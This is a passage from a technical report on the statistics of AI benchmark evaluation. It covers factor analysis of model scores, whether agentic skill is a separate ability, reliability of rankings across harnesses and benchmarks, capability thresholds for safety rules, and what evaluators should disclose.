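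In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test to 15 models working as customer-service agents for a bank. They graded each model on skills such as planning, choosing actions and recovering from errors, then compared its grade with the one predicted from seven non-agentic scores. On a 100-point scale, all three Claude models did 5 to 8 points better than predicted, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did 14 points worse. When they split the tasks into two groups and repeated the analysis on each, the gaps between the models' actual and predicted grades followed a similar order in both groups.

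Both groups of tasks used the same bank and the same harness, so this result alone can't show whether a model is strong at agentic work or just suits the setup. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, though, other studies found similar results. It ranked lower on coding sessions than on the general index, and it trailed the cheaper Gemini 3.6 Flash both in *FrontierFinance* and, by 11 points, in the banking study. This looks like a real weakness that its vendor's other models don't share. It doesn't extend to all agentic work, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in the *Business Arena* shop simulation.

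### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis is a way to look for such patterns across many benchmarks at once. The table has invented scores for five models on two question-and-answer tests and two agentic tests.

| Model | Science questions | Maths questions | Coding agent | Office agent | Average | Agentic minus questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86 | 82 | 74 | 78 | 80 | −8 |
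| B | 61 | 63 | 79 | 77 | 70 | +16 |
| C | 58 | 62 | 62 | 58 | 60 | 0 |
| D | 57 | 59 | 43 | 41 | 50 | −16 |
| E | 38 | 34 | 42 | 46 | 40 | +8 |

The method finds the weighted sum of the four test scores that varies most between models. The squared weights must add up to 1, because otherwise increasing all the weights would always increase the variation. Here every test gets the same weight, so this sum, called the first component, ranks the models by their average score. It accounts for 85% of the variation in the table.

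The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the first component. In this table, its weights are positive for the agentic tests and equally large but negative for the question tests, which produces the order in the last column. It accounts for 14% of the variation, and small differences between similar tests account for the last 1%.

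The calculation uses only the scores, with no information about which tests are agentic. An analyst has to decide from the weights what each component means, and analysts can disagree.

Even when the first component is large, the model with the best average may not rank first on the agentic tests. Model A has the best average by 10 points, but model B scores 78 on the agentic tests and model A scores 76.

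### Factor analysis and the number of factors

Factor analysis starts from an explanation of the scores. With one factor, the standardised score *z* of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

$$z_{mb}=\lambda_b F_m+u_{mb}$$

Here *F* is the model's general ability, *λ* is the benchmark's loading, and *u* is everything that affects only this benchmark, including luck. The squared loading is the share of the benchmark's variation that *F* explains, so a loading of 0.8 leaves 36% for benchmark-specific skills and noise. Principal components do not separate shared variation from benchmark-specific variation, so they can mix the two.

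Researchers then have to decide how many factors are real, because even in random data some factors are larger than others. Parallel analysis generates many random tables of the same size as the real one, in which the tests are unrelated. It keeps a factor only if it is larger than the corresponding factor in a set share of the random tables, usually 95%.

A factor's size, called its eigenvalue, is measured in units of one test's variation, so the sizes in the invented four-test table add up to 4. The first component has a size of 3.4 and the second 0.55. In random tables, the second component usually has a size of about 1 or more, so parallel analysis would keep only one factor, even though the difference between question tests and agentic tests is built into the scores. No second component could have been kept, because the first left only 0.6 for the other three. Parallel analysis protects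 against mistaking noise for a factor, but it can miss real differences that are small compared with the general one.

### Epoch's second component

The best-known sign of a separate agentic dimension comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published after the release of Gemini 3 in late 2025. It applied principal component analysis to the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component explained about half of the variation and, much like an average, gave positive weights to all the benchmarks that contributed most.

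The second component had its largest positive weights on four agentic tests: The Agent Company (0.42), OSUniverse (0.37), OSWorld (0.35) and the Factorio Learning Environment (0.33). Its largest negative weights were on two vision tests, VideoMME (−0.35) and VPCT (−0.28), and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The five models with the highest values on this component were all Claude models, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Opus 4, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and three versions of GPT-4o.

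Epoch AI thinks this matches Anthropic's priorities, particularly its focus on agentic coding. The match is only partial, because the seven benchmarks that account for over 80% of the component's weight do not include SWE-bench Verified, the best-known test of agentic coding at the time.

The evidence is also statistically weak. Epoch AI acknowledges that the second component was only borderline significant in the parallel analysis, and many of the scores behind it were estimates. Epoch AI kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and used each model's best result across reasoning settings. It then estimated each missing score from the five most similar cases, giving closer ones more weight. A model with only eight scores would have had more estimates than real results. If Claude models resemble each other, a missing score for one would be estimated largely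 from the others, which could make a family pattern look stronger than it is.

Newer results suggest that any such strength doesn't extend to all agentic tasks. The Claude models scored higher than predicted in the banking study, but the leading Claude models scored slightly lower than predicted in the teamwork comparison by Wu and colleagues.

### Studies that find a single factor

Three studies from 2026 found only one factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed scores from Artificial Analysis for 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variation. The two agentic benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and τ-Bench, had high loadings on this factor (0.83 and 0.82). Humanity's Last Exam, which has no agentic element, had a lower loading of 0.77.

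The general factor therefore explains about 70% of the variation in Terminal-Bench and 67% in τ-Bench. The remaining third could be noise, or it could partly reflect an ability that the question tests don't measure. A battery with only two agentic tests can't easily distinguish these possibilities, because a separate agentic factor would have to be estimated from those two tests alone.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found an even larger first component, which accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five older, non-agentic tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. This component had a size of 4.5 out of 5, which left about 0.5 for all the others. A second factor needed a size of 1.48 to pass parallel analysis, so the analysis could not have found one however the remaining 0.5 was divided.

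Krakauer also removed the general component and looked for specialisation in what remained. The average correlation between the tests was then −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another. But when five tests contribute about equally to a component, removing it forces each model's remaining scores to add up to roughly zero, which alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The two clearly positive correlations that remained are better evidence of separate skills. They were between competition mathematics and advanced science (0.59) and between school arithmetic and programming (0.53).

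*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is the most relevant study for agentic work. It uses Artificial Analysis scores from July 2026 on twelve benchmarks, four of which measure professional or agentic work: GDPval, Terminal-Bench, τ³-Banking and τ²-Bench. Among the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve, the first component accounted for 79% of the variation. The second had an eigenvalue of 0.91, well below the 1.57 that parallel analysis required, so the four benchmarks did not form a separate factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway and adjusted for release date, all four benchmarks did load mainly on the same factor, but the uncertainty was large.

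### Why the choice of models and tests favours one factor

Including models with a wide range of ability makes the general factor look larger, just as it raises the correlation between two benchmarks. Suppose the invented table also included two old models that score 10 on every test. The first component's share would rise from 85% to 96% and the second's would fall from 14% to 3%, even though the strengths of models A to E hadn't changed.

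*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) finds that the dominant factor in a large public leaderboard of open-weight models appears to be a proxy for parameter count. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so a factor analysis that doesn't account for size may mostly measure size.

Release date similarly raises the first component's share of the variance among newer models. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from each test, the share fell from 90% to 77%. It was 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the drop between the two periods to vendors taking more varied approaches, but groups of seven are too small to rule out chance.

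Zhu found that release date was associated with about half of the variation in the dominant factor. Adjusting for release date lowered that factor's share of what the tests have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop is uncertain, since its 95% interval includes zero. The adjustment may also remove too much, because some of what newer models gained is general ability.

Models from 2023 came out before vendors trained heavily for long tasks with tools, so their scores provide little evidence about how the newer training affects different kinds of work. A battery without agentic tests, like the one with the 90% result, can show that mathematics and science scores rise together, but not whether agentic skill rises with them.

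Percentages from different studies, such as Epoch's 50% and the 90% for five older tests, are not directly comparable because they come from different models and tests. Noisy or unusual benchmarks also lower the first component's share.

### A version of the Epoch index with four axes

A four-axis version of the Epoch index, from the summer of 2026, gives each model four abilities instead of one and each benchmark a positive weight for every ability. The predicted score is

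$$\text{predicted score}(m,b)=c_b+\frac{1-c_b}{1+e^{-\left(\sum_k a_{bk}\theta_{mk}-d_b\right)}}$$

Here *θ* is the model's ability on axis *k*, *a* is the benchmark's weight for that axis, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *c* is the score from guessing. Because the formula adds the abilities, a strong one can make up for a weak one. Two models can also rank in opposite orders on two benchmarks, which can't happen with a single axis.

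The four fitted axes correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-and-answer tests. The Remote Labor Index and SWE-bench Pro are among the benchmarks that best define the agentic axis. The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis did.

This is more flexible than a general index, but it is only modest evidence that leading models have different strengths. Only 6% of the table's cells had scores, and repeated fits produced different sets of axes until the method included the assumptions that experts do at least as well as ordinary people on every axis and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on earlier ones.

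People also took the tests, and they differ from models much more than models differ from each other. Most people do very well on abstract puzzles and close to chance on advanced science questions, while many models do the opposite. Some of the improvement over a single axis may come from representing people correctly. The axis for older tests has a different problem, which is that nobody has run most of those tests on recent leading models.

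### Predicting agentic scores from ordinary questions

If agentic skill were largely separate from other abilities, performance on non-agentic questions should predict it poorly. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 models, four agentic benchmarks and about 44,000 questions from 19 non-agentic tests.

For each agentic benchmark, their method selects 100 questions. It prefers questions on which models that score higher on the agentic benchmark tend to do better, and gives some preference to those that also reflect broad differences between the models. It then fits a formula that predicts the agentic score from the answers. To test the predictions, they left out one model at a time, selected the questions and fitted the formula using the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score.

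| Agentic benchmark | Kind of work | Average error in points | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | General assistance | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Software repairs with images | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench | Writing tests that expose bugs | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| **Average** | | **3.8** | **0.81** | **84%** |

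The predictions cost less than 1% as much as running the agentic benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, they had the smallest error in points but the least accurate ranking, probably because the models' scores were close together. The method still put almost four in five pairs of models in the right order.

These results are strong evidence that agentic scores are related to ordinary ones. They do not show that the two measure the same ability, because a question can predict a score without requiring the same skill. For SWE-bench Verified, 63 of the 100 selected questions came from two tests that use images, although the software repairs involve only text. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separated the leading models most sharply, while nearly all the models could handle the ordinary coding questions. The predictions may therefore depend partly on what kind of model is being tested.

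Leaving out only one model at a time makes that model easier to predict, because 11 of the 14 models had a relative from the same vendor among the other 13. If Claude Opus 4.5 has an unusual strength, the formula can learn what its answers look like and apply the same correction to Claude Opus 4.6. The predictions could therefore be good even if each vendor's models had their own strengths.

Guo and colleagues used a stricter check, leaving out all of a vendor's models together. Predictions based on their seven non-agentic scores had a rank correlation of only 0.42 with the 15 models' actual success on the banking tasks. Unrelated rankings would reach that level about 6% of the time. The banking study also differed from *PACE* in covering one kind of work and in using fixed scores rather than choosing questions to suit the target. Running *PACE* with whole vendors left out would show how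 much of the difference in results comes from the stricter check.

*APTBench* found that general test scores predicted agentic performance poorly. However, it measured general scores before the models' later training and agentic scores after it, and that training could have changed how the models ranked. *PACE* compared finished models on both kinds of test.

Zhu tested whether several factors predict a benchmark better than one average does, by hiding each of the twelve benchmarks in turn and predicting its scores from the other eleven. For the four professional and agentic benchmarks, the average of the others explained 77% of the variation and three factors explained 81%. This small improvement was statistically clear with the simple linear methods, which fitted best, but it reversed with methods based on decision trees. With the linear methods, using three factors also improved predictions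 for the other eight benchmarks by about as much. The benchmarks therefore seem to contain more information than a single number captures, but the extra information is not specific to agentic work.

### One underlying ability or many

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for a large general factor. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a vendor that improves it makes its model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes separate work. Customers want models that can do many things, so vendors do all of this work at once and the scores still rise together.

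A factor analysis alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Krakauer points to the same problem in research on human intelligence, where a general factor can summarise test results without causing them. Removing the effect of release date doesn't settle the question either. Among models released in the same month, the richest vendors' models may lead on most tests because those vendors spent more on every kind of training.

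The two explanations lead to different predictions about new kinds of work. Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark of something unusual that no model has trained on and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. They should if one ability drives everything, but if abilities are separate, the general ranking should be a poor guide to scores on the new task until vendors start training for it. This is hard to do because outsiders do not know what the training data contain and so cannot tell what is unusual for a model. Tests on which the best models fail also attract more attention, which could make exceptions to the general ranking look more common than they are.

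Training experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers control what the model learns. They can train a model on one kind of work and test it on others. Shibaev and colleagues found that training for one software-repair benchmark brought almost no improvement on other coding tasks, which supports the idea that the abilities are separate. But when Zhang and colleagues gave models equal preparation, the rankings on 24 question-and-answer benchmarks became much more alike, which suggests a common ability partly hidden by differences in training.

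Both results could be right if the long first stage of training builds a broad ability and later training adds narrower skills. This would also fit the large general factor and the smaller differences that remained in the banking study. A stronger test would be to take several models of similar general ability, train each the same amount on a different kind of agentic work, and test all of them on every kind with the same harness. If each model improved mainly at the work it was trained on, the abilities would be largely separate. If all the models improved by similar amounts on everything, the training would have strengthened something the abilities share.

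## Designing an evaluation whose ranking supports the claim

An evaluator has to decide which differences between models a ranking should reflect, but doesn't have to settle how many abilities models have. The same results can support one claim well and another badly. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, all nine benchmarks reliably ranked combinations of model and harness, but several could hardly rank the models themselves. An evaluator therefore needs to decide on the claim first and choose the models, harnesses, benchmarks and tasks based on it.

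### Stating the claim

A claim should specify whether it is about a model or a system, a ranking or an absolute score, and one kind of work or many. These choices determine what counts as noise and where more testing helps.

| Claim | What counts as noise | What to add first |
|---|---|---|
| System A is better than system B at this job | Choice of tasks, luck in single runs | Tasks from the job |
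| Model A is better than model B at this job | Choice of tasks, luck, fit between model and harness | Harnesses |
| Model A is better than model B at agentic work in general | Choice of tasks, luck, fit with the harness, fit with the benchmark | Benchmarks, then harnesses |
| System A can do at least 80% of this job | Choice of tasks, luck, difficulty of the chosen tasks | Tasks as hard as the real ones |

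A company that has already chosen its software needs only the first kind of claim. Public leaderboards usually imply the second or third kind, because readers will use the models in software that the evaluator never tested.

It also helps to write the claim down before seeing any results. A table with a dozen models and several benchmarks will nearly always contain a few striking reversals in rank, so a claim chosen afterwards to fit one of them is much weaker than the same claim made in advance.

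### Choosing the models

Suppose an evaluator compares three new proprietary flagship models with five open-weight models and finds a 15-point gap. If all five open-weight models are older and smaller, the gap could come from access type, age or size, and no analysis of these eight models can separate the causes.

A better sample might include three models from each of two proprietary and two open-weight vendors: the current flagship, a smaller, cheaper model released at about the same time, and the previous flagship. These twelve models would include four pairs that differ mainly in size and four that differ mainly in age.

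The comparison between access types is still weak, because it depends on only four vendors. If vendors' averages vary with a standard deviation of 6 points within each access type, the gap between types has a standard error of 6 points with two vendors per type and 4.2 points with four. A 10-point gap would then be 1.7 standard errors with two vendors per type and 2.4 with four. For this comparison, adding vendors helps more than adding models from the same vendors. A vendor that releases both kinds of model, such as OpenAI, also allows a comparison within one company if the models are similar in size and age.

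The sample should also cover the same range of models as the claim. If the claim is about leading models, the sample should be mostly leading models, because including older ones makes almost any two rankings agree.

Adding more models to an evaluation helps little beyond a certain point. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues removed each of the leaderboard's 54 models in turn and recalculated the sources of variation. The share due to lasting differences between models stayed between 2.8% and 3.6%. They conclude that once the models are reasonably diverse, the budget is better spent on good benchmarks, more tasks and more harnesses. Their advice does not apply to short lists of models, where a single model can change the result, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in the investment research comparison.

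### Crossing models with harnesses

The clearest design runs every model in every harness. Twelve models in four harnesses make 48 combinations, which may be too expensive. A cheaper design runs all twelve models in one harness and four of them, from different vendors, in the other three, which makes 24 combinations. This gives an estimate of how much the ranking changes between harnesses. However, it can reveal a poor fit between model and harness only for the four models that ran everywhere, so any other model with a surprising rank should also run in the remaining harnesses.

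An incomplete design, in which not every model runs in every harness, must at least connect all the models through shared harnesses. Suppose model A runs in harnesses 1 and 2, model B in harnesses 2 and 3, and model C only in harness 4. We can compare A and B in harness 2, but we can't tell whether C's score comes from the model or its harness.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard barely meets this requirement. Nine of its 54 models ran on every benchmark, and one harness ran on eight of the nine benchmarks. But 11 of the 13 harnesses ran on only one benchmark each, so their results can't show whether a harness works well in general or only on that benchmark.

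### Why more benchmarks help when the number of tasks is fixed

For a claim about agentic work in general, it matters how an evaluator spreads the tasks over benchmarks. If every model attempts every task in every harness, a model's average score can be written as

$$\bar y_m=F_m+\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_b B_{mb}+\frac{1}{n_H}\sum_h H_{mh}+\frac{1}{n_T}\sum_t T_{mt}+\frac{1}{n_T n_H}\sum_{t,h} e_{mth}$$

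Here *F* is the model's general level, which the ranking should reflect. *B* is how much better or worse than usual the model does on a particular benchmark, *H* is the same for a harness and *T* for a task, and *e* is everything else, including luck. There are $n_B$ benchmarks, $n_H$ harnesses and $n_T$ tasks in total. (The formula again leaves out effects that are the same for all models.)

The average of *n* independent terms has a variance equal to the variance of one term divided by *n*. The noise in the ranking is therefore

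$$\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2=\frac{\sigma_{MB}^2}{n_B}+\frac{\sigma_{MH}^2}{n_H}+\frac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_T}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_T\,n_H}$$

Spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks shrinks the first term and changes no other term. If all 200 tasks come from one benchmark and a model suits it, the advantage affects all 200 results and doesn't average out. With four benchmarks, four such advantages or disadvantages partly cancel. Hardy and colleagues prove this for a slightly longer formula, which also allows a model to suit a harness only on certain benchmarks, a source of noise that also shrinks with more benchmarks.

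In an invented example, the variance between models is 1, the model-benchmark variance is 1, the model-harness variance is 0.5, the model-task variance is 1 and the residual variance is 3.29. With 200 tasks from one benchmark, each run in two harnesses, the noise is 1 + 0.25 + 0.005 + 0.008 = 1.263, and the reliability is 1/(1 + 1.263) = 0.44. The table shows other ways to divide the runs among benchmarks, harnesses and tasks.

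| Benchmarks | Tasks in total | Harnesses | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 400 | 0.44 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.44 |
| 4 | 200 | 2 | 400 | 0.66 |
| 9 | 200 | 2 | 400 | 0.73 |
| 9 | 54 | 2 | 108 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 100 | 4 | 400 | 0.80 |

Six tasks from each of nine benchmarks give a more reliable general ranking than 50 tasks from each of four, with about a quarter of the runs. With four benchmarks, benchmarks and harnesses contribute equally to the noise, at 0.25 each. With more than four, harnesses contribute more, and testing half as many tasks in twice as many harnesses raises reliability from 0.73 to 0.80 with the same number of runs.

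These gains assume that each new benchmark separates the models about as well as the old ones and costs nothing to set up. Pooling is the right choice for ranking models on agentic work in general, but a buyer with one job needs tests of that job, because a model's advantage at it is part of what the test should measure. If a single benchmark represents the job, the model-benchmark variance counts as signal rather than noise, and 200 tasks from that benchmark have a reliability of 2/2.263 = 0.88. An average over nine other benchmarks would explain only about 36% of the variation between models on that job.

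### Measured gains from pooling

Agentic benchmarks rank models differently enough that it matters whether an evaluation uses several of them. Across the 36 pairs of benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kendall's coefficient ranges from −0.40 to 0.59, and the published values average 0.22. At that average, two benchmarks put about 61% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. Noise and differences in which harnesses each model used account for part of this disagreement.

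Hardy and colleagues estimate that moving from one benchmark to all nine, with the same number of tasks, would raise the reliability of a general model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. The full set of evaluations cost more than $47,000, but a balanced division of tasks would achieve similar reliability for about $19,000. About 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144, which is 83% less than the cost of the full set. These estimates are projections from the fitted variances, not results from a new evaluation.

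They also drew random samples of tasks and compared the resulting rankings with the ranking from the full set. With 15 tasks per benchmark, the average rank correlation was 0.93, but the top model was the same in only 83% of samples. With 30 tasks, it was the same in 99%. Sorting models into broad groups therefore takes far fewer tasks than identifying the best one.

The quality of the benchmarks in an evaluation matters as well as their number. Removing CORE-Bench Hard, which separates models best, reduced the estimated reliability more than removing any other benchmark did, and the remaining eight could no longer reach about 0.67.

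In the most direct check, Hardy and colleagues ranked models by their estimate of each model's general level and by a plain average of its benchmark scores, then compared both rankings with results on four other benchmarks. Before each comparison, they left out any of the nine benchmarks that overlapped with the new one.

| New benchmark | Models | Plain average | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|---|
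| BFCL v4 (tool calls) | 7 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 6 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| **Mean Kendall coefficient** | | **0.463** | **0.789** |

The estimated level did better on all four, but there were so few models that the 95% intervals for the differences all include zero. Because both rankings use the same benchmarks, the result mainly supports the way Hardy and colleagues combined the scores, although they present it as support for task diversity. A plain average penalises a model that happened to run on hard benchmarks or in poor harnesses, and their method adjusts for this.

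Lin and Lin tested the effect of breadth using their collection of developer-reported scores. They replaced ten selected benchmarks with all the eligible ones, keeping the models and the method of combining scores the same. The average rank correlation with held-out benchmarks rose from 0.804 to 0.839 (95% interval for the gain, 0.018 to 0.052). The gain is clear but small, perhaps because the original ten already covered several kinds of ability.

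Near-duplicate benchmarks add less information than their number suggests. When Lin and Lin added copies of existing benchmarks and weighted all benchmarks equally, models moved by an average of 1.95 places, although the copies contained no new information. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions reduced this to 0.63 places. This weighting barely changed how well the ranking predicted new benchmarks, so its main benefit is to stop a popular type of test from dominating the ranking.

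### Dividing the budget

Benchmarks differ too much in cost for equal spending on each to make sense. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that running one agent cost a median of $276 on Online-Mind2Web and $66 on CORE-Bench Hard. CORE-Bench Hard also ranks models far more reliably. An evaluator who wants a general ranking should therefore spend more on benchmarks like it, though a claim about performance on websites still requires website tasks.

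Tasks that every agent passes or every agent fails cannot affect a benchmark's ranking. The information a task provides is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of agents that pass it. That product is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.21 at 30% and 0.09 at 10%. Ndzomga therefore kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed, which cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%.

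The best task-selection methods predicted the full benchmark's ranking with average correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 across five ways of holding back agents for testing. They predicted the scores less well, explaining 90% of the variation when the test held back one agent at a time and 65% when it held back a whole harness.

Ndzomga ranked systems and asked whether a subset of tasks gives the same order as the full set. A small subset can reproduce the full ranking accurately even if that ranking would change in another harness, so this work is consistent with the evidence that harnesses can change the order of models.

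The filter has other limits. SciCode had only four tasks in the middle range, too few to use. Tasks of medium difficulty for last year's agents may be easy for this year's, so evaluators need to rerun the full set periodically. The average on the selected tasks does not show how often a system would succeed on the whole job. For a rough forecast, ordinary questions chosen by the method in *PACE* cost even less.

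### Testing the ranking on new tasks

A ranking is useful only if it holds on tasks the evaluator did not use. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, an IBM-led team (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) argues that leaderboards should focus on this property, which they call predictive validity. They define it as the correlation between the ranking on the original tasks and the ranking on new ones, and propose three tests of increasing difficulty.

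1. Split the tasks at random and compare the rankings on the two parts. A failure here is serious, but passing shows little.
2. Leave out one kind of work at a time. For agents that maintain industrial equipment, for example, does a ranking on chillers hold for hydraulic pumps?
3. Reword the tasks without changing what they require, by paraphrasing them, renaming equipment, shifting dates or adding irrelevant details.

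A correlation describes a whole ranking, so it cannot by itself determine which agent goes first. The paper therefore proposes a score for each agent:

$$PV=\alpha\,\bar Y-\beta\,\sigma_{\text{rank}}-\gamma\,\text{IQR}$$

The composite score is the agent's average score minus two penalties, one for how much the agent's rank varies across the tests and one for uneven results, measured by the interquartile range of its task scores. The weights are still undecided. The interquartile range penalty would behave strangely on pass/fail tasks, since an agent that passes half of them would get the full penalty and one that passes 10% would get none.

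The position paper does not test its proposal. It sets out conditions under which the team would consider itself wrong, including the correlation with new tasks reaching 0.85 in at least two of the three tests. But a low correlation would not prove that the ranking fails to transfer, because noise in the scores also lowers the correlation.

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which teams built agents for industrial maintenance and could see their scores on 11 public tasks. The organisers then ran each team's best public entry on 11 hidden tasks about new types of equipment. The correlation between public and hidden rankings was 0.69 for the 20 teams in the planning track and −0.13 for the 13 teams in the execution track.

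The 95% interval for the second figure runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, so the public ranking clearly did not closely predict the hidden one. The small number of tasks could be the main reason. One task was worth 9 points, and a score near 54% on 11 tasks has a standard error of about 15 points. The public leader solved eight public tasks and five hidden ones, while two other teams solved five public tasks and seven hidden ones. Luck could produce changes of this size even if both sets of tasks measured the same skill. All teams had to use the same model, Llama 3 70B, so the result applies to the software around a model, not to rankings of models.

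The final scoring also had problems. Public tasks counted for 60% and hidden ones for only 30%, although the hidden tasks better tested whether an agent could handle new work. The remaining 10% was for similarity to the expected answer, but the organisers entered this measure on a scale of 0 to 1 and the other scores on a scale of 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect. Putting it on the same scale would have swapped the top two teams. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues tried 80 combinations of this scale and the weights of the two tracks, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

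A convincing test of predictive validity would need many more tasks in each set and a repeat run to show how much of the disagreement is noise. It would also need results from real use, such as how often operators overrule the agent. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* acknowledges that such data are still missing.

### Scores used as thresholds

Scores may change a lot on new tasks even when the ranking stays the same. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* describes an agent benchmark on predicting equipment faults where the pass rate was 84.1% for bearings and 42.7% for motors, though the tasks had the same format. On another set of tasks, vaguer wording lowered the pass rate from 80.6% to 48.6%. If every system's score fell by a similar amount, the ranking would stay the same, but a decision that requires a 60% pass rate would change.

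Safety rules for advanced AI often depend on decisions of this kind. They use capability thresholds, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines as levels of performance or capability that trigger specific mitigation measures. For example, a developer might have to add safeguards once a model can carry out a certain share of cyberattack tasks.

Anything that makes all the scores higher or lower is harmless in a ranking but becomes an error in an absolute score. The reliability of a model's score on one benchmark is therefore

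$$\Phi=\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\dfrac{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_T}+\dfrac{\sigma_H^2+\sigma_{MH}^2}{n_H}+\dfrac{\sigma_{HT}^2+\sigma_e^2}{n_T\,n_H}}$$

The ranking formula leaves out the variance in task difficulty (*T*), in harness quality (*H*) and in how well harnesses suit particular tasks (*HT*). In the earlier example with 50 tasks and two harnesses, the ranking had a reliability of 0.77. If the variance is 5 for *T*, 1 for *H* and 0 for *HT*, the scores have a reliability of only 0.53. Unlimited tasks would raise it to 0.57.

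On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Hardy and colleagues found that scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, and that on several the reliability of the scores was close to zero. They advise against using these data for absolute claims. The reason is that the choice of benchmark affects the score much more than the choice of model does. By their estimates across all the benchmarks, a model that succeeds half the time on a benchmark of average difficulty would succeed about 8% of the time on one that is one standard deviation harder. A model one standard deviation better would succeed about 69% of the time on the average benchmark.

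A threshold should specify the tasks, the harness and the limits on time and cost. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), industry thresholds often don't make clear whether they assess the model's own capability or its capability combined with factors in its environment. To show that a model is not dangerous, evaluators should use several strong harnesses and report the highest score, since an attacker could choose the best harness.

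They should also compare the threshold with the upper end of the interval, not just with the score. A model that passes 7 of 50 tasks scores 14%, but its 95% Wilson interval runs from 7% to 26%, so this result would not show that the model's true pass rate is below a threshold of 20%.

Another approach is to set the threshold on the speed of progress. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) does this for automated AI research, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compares Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which scores 161, with Claude Opus 4.5, which was released 134 days earlier and scores 145. The 16-point gain is about 2.7 times the baseline rate of growth, well below the threshold of five times. Comparing Mythos with the more recent Claude Opus 4.6, which scores 152, would give 3.3 times, but the method requires at least three months between models to reduce the effect of errors in the scores.

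Comparing growth rates works even though the index has an arbitrary zero point and unit. The result for Mythos is also fairly secure, because it gained 16 points and would have needed about 30 to cross the threshold. However, the index measures general capability, so a model could become much better at AI research without its score on the index rising unusually fast.

For an agent that works without supervision, the average may be the wrong score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) recommends also reporting the worst result, the average of the worst 20% of runs, and the share of runs above a set score. The worst result depends on the number of runs. An agent that fails 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one failure in ten runs and a 92% chance in fifty, so evaluators should fix the number of runs in advance.

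### What to publish with a ranking

Readers can check a claim only if they know what the evaluator ran. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) starts from two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. The reports used different harnesses, and after spending an afternoon on them, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still could not tell which score to cite.

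Moghadasi and Ghaderi then graded twelve well-known benchmark papers on how fully each described the benchmark version, the harness, the model settings, the cost and the types of failure, scoring each item 0, 0.5 or 1. The eight papers on agentic benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older question-and-answer or coding tests averaged 0.66. They attribute part of the gap to the harness item, which applies only to agents. But the agentic papers scored slightly better on that item than on the others, and would average 0.36 without it.

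None of the eight agent papers reported what it cost to run the models or identified the test environment by a digest, a code calculated from its exact contents. Some gave a name and version label instead, but the same label can later point to different software.

One person graded the papers, relying on abstracts and code repositories when the full text failed to load, so another grader might score some of them differently. The audit covers the papers that introduced these benchmarks, not the leaderboards that use them today. It measures how much the papers disclose, so a carefully run evaluation can get a low grade if its paper discloses little.

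For a ranking of models, the most useful details are those that let readers test other explanations for a rank gap:

- the exact model version, date, reasoning effort and provider
- the harness version, instructions, tools and environment digest
- the limits on steps, time and spending, and how many runs reached them
- the result of every run on every task, with its cost and the reason for any failure
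- the scoring formula, and how the order changes under reasonable alternatives

Results for each task matter most, because other researchers can use them to recalculate intervals, remove faulty tasks or apply a different scoring rule without paying for new runs. Developers who must keep a benchmark's tasks private can still publish these results under anonymous task numbers.

### A worked report on Claude Opus 5.5

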